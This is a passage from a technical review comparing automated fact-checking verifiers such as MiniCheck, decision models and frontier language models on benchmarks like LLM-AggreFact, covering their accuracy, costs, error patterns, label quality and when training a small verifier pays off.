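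Together the two methods produced only 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 ANLI pairs that earlier models had misclassified, then trained Flan-T5, a 770-million-parameter model, on the combined data. They tested it on a new benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which combined ten datasets of documents, claims and human labels. Most of the claims came from language models. The score is balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets, and the costs are for running the whole benchmark in 2024.

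| Model | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 |
| AlignScore, an earlier specialised checker | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | $4.75 |
| Flan-T5 trained on all of ANLI | 61.4 | $0.24 |
| T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained on several NLI datasets | 61.0 | $7.39 |

MiniCheck scored within a point of GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Most of the improvement came from its training data, because the same network trained only on ANLI scored 13 points lower, as did a model 14 times its size trained on ordinary NLI data. The clearest evidence for the synthetic examples comes from AlignScore, which had already been trained on 4.7 million examples. Adding 14,000 synthetic examples from Tang and colleagues raised its score from 70.4 to 72.7.

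Splitting each claim into facts before checking it raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, while multiplying the number of checks by two to four. This is a weaker result than Kamoi and colleagues found on WiCE, possibly because the newer models already account for every part of a claim.

### Successors and the standing in November 2026

Bespoke Labs soon scaled up the method with a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* introduced it as the best model on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. According to *Verifying the Verifiers*, the model was trained on 21,000 synthetic examples from Llama 3.1 405B and 14,000 examples from ANLI. In January 2026, *InFi-Check* still described MiniCheck as the state of the art for two-label checking. In April 2026, *ThinknCheck* presented a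 compact model trained to write brief reasoning before its answer.

By 15 November 2026, "decision models" had taken the first five places on the leaderboard (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026, *GauntletScore*). These models choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability instead of writing text. They can also be used for tasks other than fact-checking, such as routing customers' requests. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, with 27 billion parameters, led with an average of 79.5, and the fifth-placed model was a point behind. Its nine-billion-parameter version scored 77.8.

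Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which they sell, combines the answers of three models. It scored 79.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.5 to 80.5, so it is not clearly ahead of nimble-v4-max.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because the benchmark has since gained an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. On the original ten, nimble-v4-max averages about 78.4, three points more than GPT-4 and nearly four more than MiniCheck in 2024. That is modest progress for two and a half years, and it varies by dataset. On WiCE, nimble-v4-max scores 87.1, compared with 72.2 for the 2024 MiniCheck. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions from specialists, it scores 60.4, compared with 59.0. The 2024 MiniCheck is two points ahead on summaries of CNN articles, but that dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, so the gap means little.

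Some of the remaining errors are in the labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (June 2025) examined 1,749 claims from LLM-AggreFact and three other sources and judged 6.7% of them mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Correcting the mislabelled claims and removing the ambiguous ones changed the ranking of the models. Bespoke's MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine, although its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2. The macro-F1 of OpenAI's o1 rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4.

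However, this correction probably favours large language models. The researchers reconsidered a label only if at least one of four such models gave a different label and three automatic judges approved that model's reasoning. Wrong labels that all four models also gave therefore stayed in the data. The researchers left those four out of the ranking, but other language models are likely to give many of the same labels.

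### Similar accuracy, different errors

Two models with the same balanced accuracy can behave very differently in use. In October 2026, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev 1.13.0, one of the leading decision models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 LLM-AggreFact claims.

| | Jev 1.13.0 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3 | 73.8 |
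| Unsupported claims accepted | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, and Jev was 187 times cheaper. But Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 28. Judging by the published figures, Astra offset this advantage by rejecting 25 more of the 297 supported claims than Jev did.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. At these rates, Jev would miss 23 of the 100 and Astra would miss 14. Astra would cost $8.88 more, or about a dollar for each additional error caught, and would wrongly reject about 76 more supported claims than Jev. Astra is probably worth using for medical advice, but may not be for a tool that flags sentences for a busy editor.

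Do Rosario and Atef also tried sending Astra only the claims that Jev classified with low confidence. This matched Astra's accuracy at a third of the cost, but sending the same number of randomly chosen claims worked as well, and the combined system still accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims.

The test may understate what Astra can do. The prompt did not allow written reasoning, and at the main setting Astra also used no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. A higher reasoning-effort setting raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, but it was tested with the same prompt, and nobody tried one that encouraged Astra to work through the evidence.

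Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern in November 2026 on a larger sample of 2,992 claims. An unnamed general-purpose frontier model caught 79.5% of the unsupported claims and accepted 79.7% of the supported ones. Two decision models caught about 67% of the unsupported claims but accepted 89% of the supported ones. All three had balanced accuracy between 77.8% and 79.6%.

Part of this difference may come from how much support each model requires before it accepts a claim. A decision model returns a probability, and these tests counted 0.5 or higher as "supported". A developer who wants fewer false approvals can raise that threshold. OpenAI's interface doesn't provide probabilities for Astra, so Astra's strictness is harder to adjust.

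### Comparisons without a trained verifier

Neither of these tests included a model trained on the target's own claims. Two other comparisons from 2026 that seem to include one are poor evidence about fine-tuning because both are flawed.

In the August 2026 benchmark by Usmanova and colleagues, a fine-tuned Longformer, an older model for long texts, had a macro-F1 of 60.7 on ClimateCheck's claims from social media. It was trained on the claims alone, so it must have learned which kinds of claims tend to receive each label. Llama 3.1 70B scored 32.0 with retrieved evidence and 44.8 without it. These results show that ClimateCheck's claims contain a good deal of information about their labels and that bad evidence can be worse than none. They don't show that a fine-tuned model is better at judging evidence, because the Longformer was given no evidence.

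The benchmark's test of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, is more informative. Usmanova and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only the evidence. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved by word matching | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Retrieved, with a second search if the model asked for one | 47.6% | 56.4% |
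| Gold | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model. The size of the drop on AVeriTeC supports this conclusion, but the scoring may exaggerate the drop. If a claim is false and the search returns nothing useful, NEI is the right verdict on that evidence, but the scoring counts it as an error. A model that used its memory instead of the evidence would score higher.

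The scores without evidence also make it hard to tell how well Opus uses evidence. Adding gold evidence raised the number of correct verdicts by only four on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck. AVeriTeC's claims come from fact-checking websites, so Opus's training data may include many of them, along with their verdicts. A fair test of verification would need claims that the model can't judge correctly without evidence.

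The November 2026 study of scientific claims by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues has a different problem, which is that its scoring rule ignored the NLI model's probability for "neutral". The language models had macro-F1 scores of 0.794 (Qwen3 8B), 0.720 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.639 (Mistral 7B), all far above the NLI model's, but the results for the two sources of claims show how much the rule mattered. On claims from SciFact, none of which were NEI, the NLI model's accuracy was 74%, and the language models' ranged from 70% to 78%. On claims from CliniFact, a clinical dataset in which most were NEI, the NLI model's accuracy was 27%, and the language models' ranged from 79% to 84%.

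The NLI model got 978 of the 1,025 NEI claims wrong, but for 61.5% of those it gave "neutral", the label for uninformative evidence, a probability above 90%. A rule that answered NEI in such cases would have raised its recall on NEI from 5% to about 63%. That would still be well below Qwen3's 96%, and the rule would also have made some correct verdicts wrong, because the model gave "neutral" a probability above 90% on some supported claims too.

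Qwen3 made the opposite mistake and labelled a third of the supported claims NEI. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues hoped to combine the models' strengths by accepting a definite verdict only when both models agreed. This rule lowered Qwen3's macro-F1 to 0.739, because it overturned 133 correct verdicts and fixed only 11 wrong ones.

Jin and colleagues' medical models from 2026 are a better guide to how a verifier performs when it is trained on the target domain and tested with evidence. They roughly matched GPT-5 with only three billion parameters each, so training in the target domain can make up for a large difference in size.

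### What larger models have fixed and what persists

SNLI models were useless in a pipeline because they found a contradiction in almost any unrelated sentence. Large language models mostly avoid this error. Gemini 1.0 Ultra recognised 90.5% of RefNLI's neutral pairs. In November 2026, Qwen3 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, recognised 96% of NEI claims in a clinical dataset it had never trained on. DeFactoNLP's synthetic pairs taught a model that a sentence on the right subject can still be uninformative, and current language models need much less help with this.

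They are less reliable when the evidence supports most of a claim but not all of it. The unsupported claims in LLM-AggreFact are often of this kind, such as a summary with one wrong detail. GPT-6 Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims in its sample in October 2026, and the frontier model that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted about 20% in November. Disputed labels probably account for some of these errors but are unlikely to account for all of them. Hobbs and Hinson's system reduced such errors on CNN summaries by checking each summary one sentence at a time. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, whereas one of its component models, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21.

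Claims that combine several facts are still harder for small models. In June 2025, Bespoke's MiniCheck scored well below o1 on two datasets that require multi-step reasoning, although further synthetic training narrowed the gap. Verifiers of any size also depend on the search finding the evidence.

It is also unclear how well the newest small models distinguish a refutation from missing evidence. LLM-AggreFact and TRUE both merge these into one label, so a model could lead either benchmark and still classify unrelated sentences as refutations. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to remove unsupported sentences from a chatbot's answers, but a fact-checker needs the distinction to avoid calling an unproven claim false.

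### When a small verifier is still worth training

Cost used to be the main reason to train a decision model. Tang and colleagues estimate that checking a biography of 110 to 150 words takes 130 to 205 comparisons, because the biography contains dozens of facts and each must be checked against five documents. At the prices that Do Rosario and Atef measured, 200 comparisons would cost about $1.79 with GPT-6 Astra and one cent with Jev. Developers can now get this saving by renting a decision model, so high volume alone is no longer enough reason to train a new one.

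A stronger reason is that the task needs a label or standard of evidence that ready-made models don't use. A score on a two-label benchmark doesn't show whether a model can separate "refuted" from "not enough information". Similarly, a general model may not follow FEVER's rule that a Colombian singer might also be Canadian unless it is given the rule or trained on it.

Companies change and withdraw their hosted models, so a result from one may be impossible to reproduce later. For this reason, Hobbs and Hinson plan to replace the commercial models in their system with ones they train and host themselves. A small verifier is practical for training other models to be more factual, which can require millions of judgments.

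Before training a model, a developer should test an existing one on real claims from the target domain, with worked examples in the prompt. Nine examples improved 11 of the 12 language models in *Verifying the Verifiers*, and o1 with examples did best overall. If the existing model does well, synthetic data may add little, as with Qwen 2.5 in *SynClaimEval*. Otherwise, the developer should choose training data that targets the model's errors. A model that misses one wrong detail among several facts should be trained on pairs like MiniCheck's. A model that treats related text as a refutation should be trained on uninformative sentences from the system's own search results, with their labels checked.
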